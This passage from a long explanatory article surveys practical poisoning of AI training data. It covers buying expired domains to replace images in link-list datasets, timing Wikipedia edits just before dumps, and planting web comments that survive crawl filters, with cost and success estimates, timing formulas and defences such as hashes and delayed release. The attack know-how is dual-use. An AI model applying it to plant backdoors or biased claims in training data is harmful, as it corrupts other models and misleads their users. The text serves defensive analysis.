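- At least half of its requests to those domains were for images in the dataset.

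For CC-3M, 2,401 IP addresses sent requests in a typical month. The first test alone left 70 of them, the second alone left 2,007, and both together left 64. The paper's summary table lists a lower figure for CC-3M, at least 29 downloads a month, and figures as low as two a month for other datasets.

In total, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. The paper gives the logging period as six months in one place and twelve in another, so the monthly average is uncertain.

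The order of the requests supports the count. An index lists addresses in random order, and most downloaders of Conceptual 12M requested the images in exactly that order, which ordinary visitors would have no reason to do. Some finished within hours and others took weeks. About three quarters of the traffic carried the identifying text of img2dataset, a free program for downloading image lists.

The true number of downloads is probably higher. The first test may miss people who spread a download over several internet addresses or download only part of a dataset. The researchers found that people rarely download the billion-image datasets whole and often take smaller selections, such as LAION-Aesthetics. But the logs don't record how many downloaders went on to train a model, or whether anyone used such a model for something important.

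### Replaced images under fixed captions

In earlier work on poisoning image-caption models, the attacker wrote the captions. A domain buyer has to use the existing captions, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether poisoning still works. They simulated the purchases by replacing images in their own copy of LAION-400M, then trained a CLIP-type model on it.

For the first attack, the researchers chose ten ordinary object classes, such as "apple", that each appeared in at least 1,000 captions of images hosted on cheap domains that were for sale. For each class, they replaced 1,000 images whose captions contained the class name with a single unrelated picture. For "apple", the model trained repeatedly on the same picture with different captions about apples, which moved the picture's embedding towards those of the captions. The domains for all ten classes would have cost no more than $1,000.

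The trained model gave the attacker's label to six of the ten pictures. The second attack targeted the safety filter supplied with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. That filter blocks an image if its embedding is too close to that of any concept on a forbidden list. The researchers took ten harmless pictures and paired each with 1,000 captions that LAION's metadata marked as unsafe. The filter then blocked nine of the ten, though making a filter reject harmless images is different from making it accept harmful ones.

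One thousand images in 400 million is 0.00025%. The paper's main text gives this figure, but its appendix prints 0.000025%, which is ten times too small. The researchers tested all 20 attacks on a single model to save money, so the model trained on about 20,000 replaced images, or 0.005% of the dataset.

These success rates are rough because each comes from ten pictures and one training run. With six successes in ten, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%. The experiment also didn't test a backdoor.

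This version of the attack repeats the same picture 1,000 times, so removing duplicates after the download would catch it unless the attacker varied the copies slightly. LAION-400M's makers filtered the pairs with a CLIP model before publishing the list, so an image replaced later gets past that check unless the person downloading the data runs the filter again.

Training on captions written by another model may weaken the attack. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of text-to-image models now do this routinely. If the other model captions the images after they are downloaded, it describes the attacker's picture as it is, so the attacker would have to fool that model to create a false pairing. But if someone publishes the new captions with only a list of image addresses, later users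 are exposed again, because they download the images themselves and pair them with captions written for the originals.

### A search for earlier attacks

Buying expired domains is easy, and these lists had been public for years, so Carlini and colleagues checked whether someone had already poisoned them. They looked for domains that had changed owners since the dataset's release and now served different images.

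For CC-3M, the researchers still had the original image files. Among domains with more than ten images, one matched the pattern when they compared how the pictures looked. It belonged to a squatter whose server answered every image request with an advertisement. An exact comparison of the files turned up two more candidates, but both domains still had their original owners. The registrations had briefly lapsed, and the images had only been re-encoded.

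For LAION-400M, the researchers had only the embeddings from the original November 2021 release, which they compared with their own downloads from April and August 2022. They found that 175 million images (43% of the dataset) had changed by April and 183 million (45%) by August. They couldn't investigate all of the more than four million domains involved, so they examined a few thousand, including the 700 with the most changes. None of the domains they examined appeared malicious.

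The CC-3M result is fairly strong evidence that nobody had carried out a large attack of this kind on that dataset. The LAION-400M result is weaker evidence because an attacker with a few dozen images on an obscure domain could easily have escaped the sample, and the search would not have detected a change if the attacker kept the new embeddings close to the old ones. Neither search covers anything after the researchers' last downloads.

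### Integrity hashes and their cost

The standard defence is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing even one pixel gives a different code, and with a secure function nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same code. The dataset's makers compute the hash hᵢ of each image before any attack and publish it in the index. When a user's program later receives a file xᵢ′, it computes the hash H(xᵢ′) and keeps the file only if

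H(xᵢ′) = hᵢ

A domain buyer can then make images disappear from the dataset but can't replace them.

The hash check also rejects harmless changes, since websites often resize images, crop them or save them in a new format. Carlini and colleagues compared the CC-3M files from 2018 with a new download in 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A user who required matching hashes would therefore lose 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still online, to guard against an attack that no one had observed.

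Checking images against a perceptual hash loses fewer of them, because the hash changes little or not at all when a picture is only resized or re-encoded. COYO-700M supplies a perceptual hash for each image. But researchers have shown that attackers can alter one picture until its perceptual hash matches another's, so the check protects against accidental changes much better than against deliberate ones.

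Downloaders could also check the domain instead of the file. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* describes a policy that blocks requests to newly registered domains, and suggests that an administrator could adapt it to recognise domains that have expired and been registered again. For image lists, this check would accept resized pictures from websites that never changed hands. It would miss hacked websites and sometimes reject an honest owner who renewed late, as with the two domains in CC-3M.

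Published hashes protect users only if the download program checks them. FaceScrub and PubFig, two old collections of celebrity faces, both include hashes but have no official download program. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular unofficial programs for each dataset and found that only one per dataset could check the hashes, and the PubFig one did so only if the user ran a separate script.

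### The reviewers' objection

The 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted the paper but published its reviewers' reservations. The reviewers were mainly concerned that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, so they thought the paper neither broke an established defence nor revealed a new, underexplored weakness.

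Carlini and colleagues replied that the missing protection was their point, since it was absent from "every large scale dataset ever released in the last decade". Three more datasets without hashes (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) came out after they first posted the paper. They compared the problem to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a website's input. Programmers have long had a complete defence against that too, but they don't always use it.

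The reviewers were right that the defence is old and that it completely stops a later domain buyer. But the reply is more convincing about practical risk, because the defence protects only people who use it. The comparison with SQL injection understates the difficulty, since writing safe database code takes a programmer little extra effort, while checking hashes on CC-3M means discarding most of the images still online. The reply mentions this loss and says that LAION-400M's makers offered hashes as an option because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

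### Datasets and download tools in 2025 and 2026

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets added hashes of their images: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset. In 2025, the NSA and its partner agencies recommended the same defence, advising dataset makers to publish hashes and periodically download their own lists to look for changes, and users to discard any file that fails the hash check.

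LAION-5B now has a successor, Re-LAION-5B, with hashes. LAION (2024), the nonprofit that publishes the list, said in its announcement that it had computed hashes for the original images in March 2023 because of the Carlini study. By comparing these with child-protection organisations' lists of hashes of known abuse images, LAION could also remove 2,236 suspect links without opening any of them.

The hashes protect only users who check their downloads against them, although LAION wrote that they ensure no previously unknown image can enter a training set assembled from the list. LAION computed the hashes from what each address served in March 2023, but the links came from web crawls up to September 2022. If someone had replaced an image before LAION computed its hash, the check would accept the replacement and reject the original.

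The most popular download program is *img2dataset*. According to its page on PyPI, the public repository of Python software, it computes a hash of every file it downloads but compares it with a published hash only if the user asks. The page recommends the comparison to people who want to be "extra safe" and warns that it also rejects some good images.

People still use these lists. LAION's download page for the English-language part of Re-LAION-5B showed 4,269 downloads in one month, although these are downloads of the index, and it is unknown how many users went on to fetch the images. DataComp, which publishes image-caption data for training and comparing models, also has its users download the images with img2dataset. *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training*, a 2024 paper, reports that fewer than 90% of DataComp's images could still be downloaded.

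Smaller datasets have the same weakness. *Theia* (2026) describes downloading 100,000 images from Incidents1M, which is published as labels and URLs without the image files. When a link fails, the program takes another from the remaining 1.7 million. It checks that each file is complete, which catches broken downloads and error pages served in place of images, but a valid image from a domain's new owner would pass.

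Some newer tools, such as Trail of Bits' *Datasig* (2025), check a whole dataset at once. Datasig produces a compact fingerprint that lets people compare datasets without seeing the data. It uses MinHash, which applies many hash functions to every item and keeps each function's smallest result. The share of matching results estimates how much two datasets overlap. The fingerprint can help identify which dataset a developer used, but it is not sensitive enough to detect small attacks. If an attacker replaces 0.01% of the items, the two versions still overlap by about 99.98%, and a fingerprint of 1,000 values would differ in only 0.2 places on average.

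### Stored text and fresh crawls

Most large text corpora, including the Common Crawl releases behind Olmo 3, are stored copies, which buying a domain can't change. Split-view poisoning therefore doesn't apply to them in the way it applies to image lists, and someone who buys a domain today can affect only future releases.

Publishers can give images the same protection if they can store them. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a collection that keeps its own copies, partly because other people can change what an open-web link leads to. Copyright is less of an obstacle for that collection because its images are in the public domain. Most web images still present the legal and storage problems that led publishers to release lists of links.

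The attack is different when a developer runs a new crawl, because the owner of a purchased domain can then write the text and captions as well as supply the images, and can add as many pages as they like. The first factor in the inclusion probability described earlier is 1, since attackers can always put their text on their own pages, and only the other two factors remain uncertain.

Filters have a better chance of catching the poison when a developer crawls, filters and trains on the same copy of the data, because the filters run on exactly what the attacker supplied. In split-view poisoning of an index dataset, the makers select and filter the original image, but the user trains on its replacement.

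A fresh crawl has no trusted earlier version to check hashes against, so Carlini and colleagues and the NSA both suggest looking for agreement between websites, for instance by accepting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many of them. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the rule would also discard genuine material that appears only once. The NSA advises organisations that can't do the necessary checks to avoid web-crawled datasets until there is a better way to establish trust.

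## Editing Wikipedia just before it is copied

In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker adds false content to a public page shortly before a program copies it. The copy keeps the edit even if someone undoes it on the live page minutes later. The attacker can therefore poison stored copies of the web that a domain buyer can't change.

Wikipedia is an obvious target because anyone can edit it and many developers train on it. Carlini and colleagues, who proposed the attack, report that English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model, and 1.5% of the Pile dataset.

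### Why reverting an edit doesn't remove it from the copy

Wikipedia's editors often revert vandalism within a few minutes, so an attacker's edit has to be made just before the article is copied. Attackers can time this because Wikipedia's rules forbid crawling the live site, and developers instead download an official snapshot, known as a "dump", which is taken at a predictable time. Editors can repair the live article afterwards, but everyone who trains on that dump still gets the vandalised text.

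When Carlini and colleagues studied the process, English Wikipedia's dumps began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several jobs ran in parallel, and each worked through its own block of articles in order of ID number. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, published live statistics on their progress. The jobs ran at nearly the same speed each time, so if one of them reached an article five hours into one dump, it would reach it about five hours into the next:

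tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

Here t₀ is when the dump starts, tᵢ is when the program copies article i, and "prev" marks the corresponding times for the previous dump.

Dumps don't record when the program copied each article, but Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit. The copying time must fall between the last edit the dump includes and the first one it leaves out. For a single article that gap is often several days, but edits to neighbouring articles narrow it, because each job goes through its articles in order. The researchers used this method to estimate past copying times with an average error of at most 27 minutes. Predicting the next dump added up to about 30 minutes of error in most cases. They concluded that an attacker could, on average, time an edit to within an hour of the copy.

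### The chance that an edit gets in

A malicious edit enters the dump only if two things happen:

P(success) = P(the edit comes before the copy) × P(nobody reverts it before the copy)

Editing earlier raises the first chance and lowers the second.

The researchers estimated the second probability from existing edits, because they considered it unethical to plant malicious ones. They collected all edits from January 2021 to June 2022 and searched the editors' comments for words that usually signal a reversion. They assumed each reversion undid the edit immediately before it, and measured the time between the two. About 35% of reversions took more than 30 minutes, and about 32% took more than an hour.

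This method can make vandalism look shorter-lived than it was, because an editor may have been removing an older edit. The sample also leaves out edits that nobody reverted, so it doesn't show how long a plausible false statement would last. Obvious vandalism probably disappears faster than the average edit in the sample.

Carlini and colleagues then calculated the product for each article and averaged the results. To be cautious, they assumed that an edit had to come before the earliest possible copying time and survive until the latest. The best timing gave a success rate of 6.5%.

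They describe this as being able to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, but an attacker would have to edit every article to do so. English Wikipedia has more than six million articles, so that would take about 70 edits a second for a whole day. A smaller attack is easier to imagine. For 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough for a simple backdoor in earlier experiments, the attacker needs

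250 / 0.065 ≈ 3,850 edits

before allowing for bans and rate limits. The edits also have to target the same dump, because the next one will contain the repaired articles.

But the documents in those experiments were much longer than a typical edit. If each edit adds 50 tokens, 250 edits add 12,500 tokens, about 3% of the poison in the experiments. Longer insertions would add more poison but would be easier for editors to notice.

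### Wikipedia in other languages

Carlini and colleagues repeated the calculation for 35 other languages. The estimated success rate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 editions were easier to poison than the English one. At these rates, an attacker would need about 990 edits to place 250 poisoned documents in the most exposed edition, 3,050 at the median and 26,300 in the least exposed.

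Smaller editions are often more exposed because their dumps take less time and vary less in speed from one dump to the next, which makes copying times easier to predict. Some larger editions, such as Spanish and Italian, were about as exposed as the English one.

The lowest estimates don't necessarily mean that an edition is safe. When people edit a Wikipedia edition less often, there is less evidence of when the program copied each page, and the cautious assumptions lower the estimate. The researchers gave Slovak and Slovenian as examples. They also chose the words that signal a reversion without being active contributors to any edition, so the figures for individual editions are rough.

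Models for other languages often depend more on Wikipedia than English models do. A multilingual version of BERT, for example, was trained entirely on the 104 largest editions. An attacker with the same success rate can therefore affect a larger share of the training data.

### How much of a training corpus this is

Graf and colleagues object that Wikipedia is a small and untypical source. It supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the pool behind Olmo 3, so poisoning 6.5% of it would affect this share of the pool:

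0.065 × 0.00067 ≈ 0.0044%

Zhang and colleagues give a figure about 60 times higher. They wrote that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the pretraining data for OLMo, an earlier model family from the same institute, by editing Wikipedia alone. They multiplied the 6.5% by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of the data, though the product is 0.28%.

*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes version 1.6 of the corpus that Zhang and colleagues cite. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply 6.2 million of its 4,367 million documents and 4.3 billion of its 3,059 billion tokens. That is about 0.14% on either measure, so counting tokens instead of documents doesn't explain the difference. The 4.3% may be a misreading of 4.3 billion tokens.

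A different version of the corpus doesn't explain it either. Zhang and colleagues say their 100 billion training tokens are about 5% of the full dataset, which implies a total of about 2 trillion, of which 4.3 billion would be about 0.2%. The corrected estimate for version 1.6 is about 0.009%, roughly a thirtieth of the published figure.

Developers can also give Wikipedia more weight in later training stages. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reproduces the data tables for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up between 3.57% and 7.11% of tokens in the three mixes used for OLMo 2's second training stage.

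| Data | Unit | Share from Wikipedia | 6.5% of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma, as given by Zhang and colleagues | Unstated | 4.3% | 0.28% |
| Dolma 1.6 | Documents or tokens | 0.14% | 0.009% |
| Dolma 3 | Documents | 0.067% | 0.0044% |
| OLMo 2, second stage, 50-billion-token mix | Tokens | 7.11% | 0.46% |
| OLMo 2, second stage, 300-billion-token mix | Tokens | 4.86% | 0.32% |

The token figures in the last column are upper limits, because they count a poisoned article as if the attacker had written all of it. The rows for OLMo 2 also cover only one stage of training. Still, a poisoned article in the largest mix would appear four times, and because it would appear late in training, less training on clean data would follow it.

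### Objections and replies

Carlini and colleagues accept that bans and edit rate limits would probably keep a real attacker below 6.5%. They also admit they chose the best timing in hindsight, but argue that an attacker could find a similar value from older dumps.

They mainly reply that the estimate is cautious in other ways, since it is based on a single attempt per article, while a determined attacker could restore an edit each time someone removed it. Restoring edits would help with a few chosen articles, but repeated edits to the same page also attract attention.

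They also argue that 6.5% is far more than earlier poisoning attacks needed. But those attacks poisoned around 0.01% of an entire training set, while the 6.5% is a share of Wikipedia alone. The argument works for a model trained mostly on Wikipedia, such as BERT, but in Dolma 3 the poisoned share would be below 0.01%.

For large corpora, the number of documents is a better argument. In Dolma 1.6, 6.5% of the Wikipedia documents would be about 400,000, so an attacker who poisoned a small fraction of that number would still have more than 250 poisoned documents. Wikipedia text may also go through fewer filters than ordinary web pages. For example, Zhang and colleagues note that the toxicity filter used for OLMo's data did not apply to Wikipedia articles.

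None of this tests whether someone could make several thousand malicious edits in a day without being blocked. The reviewers of the Carlini paper asked whether poisoning would remain feasible at scale, and how defenders could tell trustworthy edits from untrustworthy ones. In their published reply, the researchers addressed only the reviewers' other concern, about missing integrity checks. An attack on a few little-watched articles is more plausible than one on thousands, particularly if every edit has to contain the same trigger, because an editor who spots one could search for the rest.

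### Random order and delayed release

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. The first is to copy articles in random order, so that an attacker knows the day of the copy but not the hour. If moderators take time Δ to remove an edit and the whole dump takes time D, the share of articles protected from a single edit is

1 − Δ/D

The researchers put the average time to detect vandalism at 2.5 hours. If a dump takes 24 hours, an edit stays in place for about a tenth of that time, so copying articles in random order would protect about 90% of them. Attackers could reduce that protection by using many accounts to keep restoring their edits.

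The second defence is to copy an article, wait, and then apply any corrections made by trusted moderators before releasing the dump. According to the researchers, extending the time for review from five minutes to one day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Only trusted moderators' changes should be applied, because attackers could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text.

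These figures don't fit easily with the 6.5% estimate. If 10% of malicious edits last more than a day, an attacker who edited a full day early would succeed about 10% of the time without predicting when the page would be copied. Carlini and colleagues present 6.5% as a conservative lower bound, so a higher rate wouldn't contradict them, but it would mean precise timing matters less than their method suggests. Copying pages in random order would also do little against edits that last that long.

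Delay works better against long-lasting edits, but only if someone eventually notices them. Neither defence would stop a change that looks correct to human editors. Articles with few readers and languages with few moderators would remain more exposed.

### Wikimedia's dumps and feeds in 2026

Carlini and colleagues reported the problem to researchers at Wikimedia, who acknowledged it before the paper came out. Wikimedia has since changed how it produces dumps, but it cites reliability reasons for the change.

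In January 2026 the foundation decided to publish files from a new system, Dumps 2, and to stop producing mid-month dumps, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker. The page describes the new files as more stable and doesn't mention poisoning. Monthly release halves the number of dumps an attacker can target, but each remaining dump may stay in use for longer.

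Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I* describes a prototype of the new system. A program records page changes in a set of tables as they happen, then writes the dump from those tables instead of going through the live encyclopedia article by article. The delay is at most two days. In a later Phabricator planning task, the team intended to update the main table every hour.

The old method of predicting copying times may therefore not work on the new files, but that doesn't necessarily make them safer. If the system takes every page as it stood at one known moment, an attacker doesn't need to predict when each page will be copied. The two-day limit also differs from the delay that Carlini and colleagues proposed, which protects a dump only if the system uses that time to apply later reversions.

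The old system is still partly in use. Wikimedia has deprecated its files of complete page histories and of all current pages, but a developer wrote on the January task page that there was no plan to remove "pages-articles", the file containing articles, templates and some other pages. The original attack may therefore still be possible against that file, but the success rates from 2021 and 2022 may no longer apply, because they depend on how fast the jobs run and how quickly editors respond.

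The new files include page histories, so developers can add a delay themselves without Wikimedia changing anything. For each article, they could take the most recent version that had stood for at least a day, although they would lose some genuine updates.

Developers can also get articles through Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service. According to the foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads*, Enterprise's Snapshot service provides regularly updated copies of articles as readers see them, and its On-demand service supplies individual articles. Both are available with a free account. Wikimedia's *Tech News 2026* (2026) reported in June that the free allowance had risen from 5,000 to 50,000 On-demand requests a month, and from 15 to 30 Snapshot requests.

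An outsider can't easily predict when a particular developer will request an article, but a request can still pick up a malicious edit that nobody has reverted yet. Wikimedia Enterprise also offers hourly batches, and a developer who keeps applying them will receive the reversion as well as the malicious edit. This helps only if the reversion arrives before training starts.

Software can also flag suspicious edits before anyone reverts them. In April 2026, Wikimedia Enterprise added a "revert risk" score to its data from Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of structured facts. A developer could hold high-risk changes for review, although a carefully written false statement might get a low score.

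### Code repositories and forums

Wikipedia is one of the smaller editable sources in a typical corpus. In Dolma 1.6, Soldaini and colleagues count 411 billion tokens of code from GitHub, where programmers publish and share software, and 89 billion from the discussion site Reddit. These make up about 13% and 3% of the corpus, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.14%.

The 6.5% estimate doesn't apply to these sources because people control them differently. On GitHub, a repository's owner decides which changes to accept, but anyone can create a repository and fill it with their own files. Timing hardly matters for an attacker who does this, because no editors will revert the files. The attack depends on whether the model developer selects the repository and whether its files pass the filters. To alter a well-known project, the attacker must either take over an account or get a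 maintainer to accept the change.

Carlini and colleagues complain that poisoning papers assume the attacker has access to the training data. Their complaint also covers research on code, including *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2021), which is about poisoning code-completion models. An estimate for code comparable to the one for Wikipedia would have to measure how often newly published repositories end up in a finished corpus.

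## Posting text on other people's websites

An attacker who buys a listed domain or times a Wikipedia edit knows which dataset could pick up the change, but one who comments on blog posts and news articles doesn't know whether any crawler will copy the page. Graf and colleagues studied this second attacker, who can do only what any website visitor can and has no access to a developer's data, code or models. The attacker's one advantage is that anyone can run the filtering programs that some developers publish.

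Graf and colleagues compare the attack to online propaganda, in which one operator controls many automated accounts, except that the attacker writes for crawlers instead of people. The attacker may want future models to repeat a claim, recommend a product, or perform worse.

### From the comment box to the training data

Graf and colleagues developed HalfLife, a method that estimates the inclusion probability by measuring each of its three factors. They searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 release of Common Crawl for signs of comment software. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages and used that figure as the chance that a page accepts an attacker's text.

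Posting on real websites could have harmed people, so the researchers simulated it by replacing existing comments in stored copies of web pages with short questions and answers of their own. They then extracted the plain text with Resiliparse, the program that Olmo 3's developers used. The extracted text contained 71.9% of the planted comments. On private test sites, they confirmed that a comment submitted through a WordPress form can end up in the extracted text.

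The extracted pages then went through Olmo 3's filters. The rule-based filters kept 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filters kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of the remainder:

0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 5.5%

Multiplying the three factors gives the inclusion probability:

p = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15% instead, but the published factors multiply to 0.13%.

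What the attacker writes seems to have little effect on whether it survives filtering. Pages passed the filters 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% with planted ones, a difference Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. They had a language model, GPT-4.1, reword comments over several rounds in response to earlier results, but survival did not rise significantly. The filters score whole pages, and a comment of about 37 words is usually a small part of one.

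### How many comments an attacker needs

A simple backdoor took 250 poisoned documents in the experiments described earlier. To get that many into the final data, an attacker who picks pages at random has to try about

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages

Nearly all of those pages have no comments, so there is nothing to post on. An attacker who goes only to pages with comments needs far fewer attempts:

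250 / (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300 comments

An attacker who posted only on English pages would need even fewer comments. About 2,600 would be enough if every English page passed the language filters and the other filters removed English pages at the same rate as other pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

But comments are roughly 50 tokens each, as short as the Wikipedia edits considered earlier. If the amount of text matters, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments to match the 420,000 tokens in the backdoor experiments, and would have to post about 210,000 to get them.

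Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of crawled pages before filtering and the second is a share of the documents left afterwards. Since the filters discard most pages, the poisoned share of the finished corpus would be higher than 0.13%. However, reaching that share would require a comment on every page that has comments, or about 80 million comments for one Common Crawl release, given that the releases behind Olmo 3 averaged about 2.4 billion documents.

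### Moderation, logins and private crawlers

The 3.4% includes every page where comments appear, whether or not a stranger can add one. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429, or about 23%, had a form that people could use without an account. If the same proportion applies to the main sample, the inclusion probability without an account falls to about 0.03%. The attacker still needs about 6,300 comments, but has to either search more pages for places to post them or register accounts.

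A site may also accept a comment without publishing it. WordPress, the publishing software behind 85% of the pages with comments, doesn't require a login by default. But it does by default require commenters to have a previously approved comment, according to WordPress' *Options*, a reference page for developers. WordPress' *Settings Discussion Screen* explains that the software holds a comment for moderation if the commenter's email address doesn't match that of an approved comment. Held comments don't appear on the site until an administrator approves them, according to WordPress' *Comment moderation*. A crawler that visits before then won't copy them.

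Site owners can change these settings, and Graf and colleagues did not measure how many do. They acknowledge that protections invisible in a stored page, such as spam filters, may make their estimate too high. One such filter, Akismet, comes with WordPress, but the site's owner has to switch it on. By Akismet's own count, it has blocked more than 574 billion pieces of spam.

HalfLife in effect assumes that every comment gets past moderation. If only a fraction a does, the attacker has to post

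6,300 / a

comments. That is 63,000 if one in ten appears, and 630,000 if one in a hundred does.

The sample consists of pages that Common Crawl had already copied, but a new comment can reach a dataset only if a crawler returns to the page after the comment is posted. The new copy must also survive deduplication. Graf and colleagues found that removing duplicates made no difference, but their sample came from a single release. Olmo 3's developers removed duplicates across 104 releases, and a page with one new comment is nearly identical to its older copies, so the pipeline may keep an older copy that lacks the comment.

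Common Crawl is also only a stand-in for the crawlers that large AI companies run. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues note in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) that operators of commercial crawlers don't publish what they fetch or store, so an outsider can't do the same calculation for them. Many sites also block these crawlers. By July 2025, more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, had chosen to do so.

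### Other extraction programs and filters

The 71.9% and 5.5% apply to one developer's choice of software. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same crawled pages through three extraction programs and applied the same filtering procedure to each set of results. Of the pages that survived filtering with at least one program, only 39% survived with more than one. A page that carries a comment into one company's dataset may therefore be missing from another's, even if both start from the same crawl.

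Developers have reasons to keep more of these pages. Li and colleagues found that keeping every page that survived with at least one of the three programs produced up to 71% more training text without lowering benchmark scores. This would probably help a commenter too, because each page gets three chances to survive.

Newer extraction programs may also keep more comments. *AICC* (2025) describes a program that uses a language model to find a page's main content. On forums and question-and-answer pages, its output scored 0.77 out of 1 for similarity to a reference text, compared with 0.53 for Resiliparse. But posts are the main content on those pages, so the improvement may not extend to comments under an article.

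The filters make an even larger difference. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reproduced the procedures behind three public text collections, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM, and tested them on 1,904 unfiltered pages from 2026 Common Crawl releases. The table shows how many comments an attacker would need, assuming that pages with comments survive filtering as often as other pages and that surviving pages keep all their comments. The Dolma 3 row uses the HalfLife figures.

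| Filtering procedure | Share that survives extraction and filtering | Comments needed for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | 4.0% | 6,300 |
| FineWeb | 8.7% | 2,900 |
| C4 | 15.3% | 1,600 |
| DCLM | 0.2% | 125,000 |

The DCLM figure is rough because 0.2% of the sample is only about four pages. Still, the number of comments varies by a factor of nearly 80 between public procedures, and an attacker who doesn't know the target's procedure can't tell which number applies.

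*Anti-AI in the Wild* also tested whether filters remove poisoned and clean text at different rates. The researchers took poisoned samples from three published attacks, on a film-review classifier, a code-completion model and a chatbot, and paired each sample with its clean original. The survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. The trigger word in the film reviews lowered survival only when the researchers added a perplexity filter, which the published procedures for web text don't include.

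This agrees with the HalfLife study, which found a small difference between planted and natural comments. The filters check language, format and apparent quality, so poison that resembles ordinary text survives about as often as ordinary text. On most web pages, both are still unlikely to survive.

Developers working in languages with little text online may face a greater risk. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker can more easily saturate the available text in these languages. They add that developers who publish their data sources and filters, as the Olmo team does, give attackers more information.

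### Why advertisements don't work

Advertisements seem to be another way to put text on other people's pages. Websites sell much of their advertising space through automatic auctions. When a visitor opens a page, a script runs the auction and loads the winning advertisement, and the site's owner doesn't approve each one.

Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Common Crawl saves each page as the server sends it, before any scripts run, so 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders.

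Some other crawlers run a page's scripts, so the researchers reloaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser. Most of the slots then filled, but 75.9% held an iframe, a separate document displayed inside the page. Browsers hide the contents of these iframes from the surrounding page, so a program that extracts the page's text misses them. Another 5.6% of the slots placed text directly in the page, but the researchers found only topic links generated by Google and stray code there.

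The inclusion probability for this kind of advertisement is therefore close to zero, however much the attacker pays. The study did not cover sponsored articles or advertisements that publishers place themselves. Both can contain ordinary text, but the publisher chooses or approves them, so they are hard to buy in large numbers.

### What survives rewriting

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of text in pages that had already passed all the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. The four kinds match the attacks that Zhang, Rando and colleagues used in their pretraining experiments.

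| Planted text | What had to survive | Share of documents where it did |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| A question repeated after a trigger | Exact repetition | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| A claim that one product or company is better than another | Claim | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing preserves meaning but changes the wording, so it removes poison that depends on exact strings. The harmful answers survived in 70% of documents, but usually without the trigger. A model trained on documents that contain the harmful answers but not the trigger couldn't learn to connect the two.

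If a developer trained only on rewritten pages, an attacker would need about 530,000 comments to place 250 gibberish documents, compared with about 9,700 to place 250 documents containing product claims. The 250 figure comes from a backdoor that uses gibberish, so that backdoor is among the hardest to deliver through such a pipeline.

Developers now commonly rewrite web text on a large scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes about 6.5 trillion tokens of web text rephrased for one family of language models, the largest of which was trained on 17 trillion tokens. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) used rephrasing to produce a dataset of 486 billion tokens. But developers usually combine rewritten text with other data, so rewriting protects only part of the mixture. The Trinity data also included documents rephrased in several ways, which could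 multiply any claim that survives rewriting.

Developers also use models to write new training text from prompts instead of rewriting pages. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) found that less than 0.1% of the text a poisoned model generated this way contained the poison. The attacker doesn't choose the prompts, and few of them are about the poisoned subject.

Paraphrasing doesn't stop every attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to love a particular country, religion or politician, then had it write short answers to unrelated questions. Other models fine-tuned on those answers acquired the same preference, even when a different model had paraphrased every answer first. This attack requires much more access than a commenter has, since the answers made up the whole fine-tuning dataset in the main experiments. When the researchers mixed in clean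 answers, success depended on the percentage of poisoned answers rather than their number.

### What the comments do to a model

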